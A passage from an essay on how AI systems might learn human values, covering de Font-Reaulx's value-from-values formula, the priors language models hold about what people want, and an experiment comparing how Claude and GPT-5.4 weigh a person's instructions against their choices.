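In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) starts from this last difficulty. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour hasn't revealed that preference. The problem grows with a machine's abilities, because a machine that can affect more things needs information about more of people's preferences.

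People solve such problems easily. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because we know that the stranger wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines do the same, and infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much the person expects it to change the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to someone, and that they believe a vaccination would lower their risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 15 to them, or 13 if the injection itself is worth −2. A standard utility function would record only the 13. It could not show that the person would stop wanting the vaccination if they became immune in some other way.

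The formula works best for reasoning from a person's basic values to the means of achieving them. Reasoning from the means back to the values leaves the final goal uncertain, since someone who gets vaccinated may fear flu, want to protect a grandparent or have an employer who insists. The formula also requires knowing the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not answer, whether a machine should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. His proposal is conceptual, and he reports no experiments.

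### What language models already assume about people

De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics could predict people's values about unprecedented events. Language models weaken this objection because their training text contains people's reasons as well as their choices. A model trained on text about stings, sleep and fear can predict what most people think about scorpions in bedrooms, even if that question never appeared in the text.

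Such a model therefore starts with a prior about what people value. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, this prior let Claude predict 65% of the choices of people it knew nothing about, 15 points above a coin toss. The 13 choices added only 9 more points. Part of the prior is just knowing that people take the plainly better lottery when there is one. But the prior may also explain why short instructions work at all. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight and forgets to rule out an extremely long layover. An agent with a good prior would infer the missing condition.

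In practice, priors of this kind can supply the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks. A language model given a record of the lost chess game can infer that the player probably wanted to win and blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the model learned to call such moves blunders from people and so inherits their assumptions without independent evidence that they are right. This works well where people agree, as they do about chess, but predicting text doesn't require a model to settle their disagreements. The model may also misjudge an unusual person, because the prior reflects what is common.

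Developers therefore influence which assumptions a model acts on, whether or not they mean to. Ellis and Huang also gave each model a person's choices and instructions together. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies train their models. Whatever the cause, the models differ in how much weight they give to instructions relative to choices, so they could order different lunches for the same doughnut buyer.
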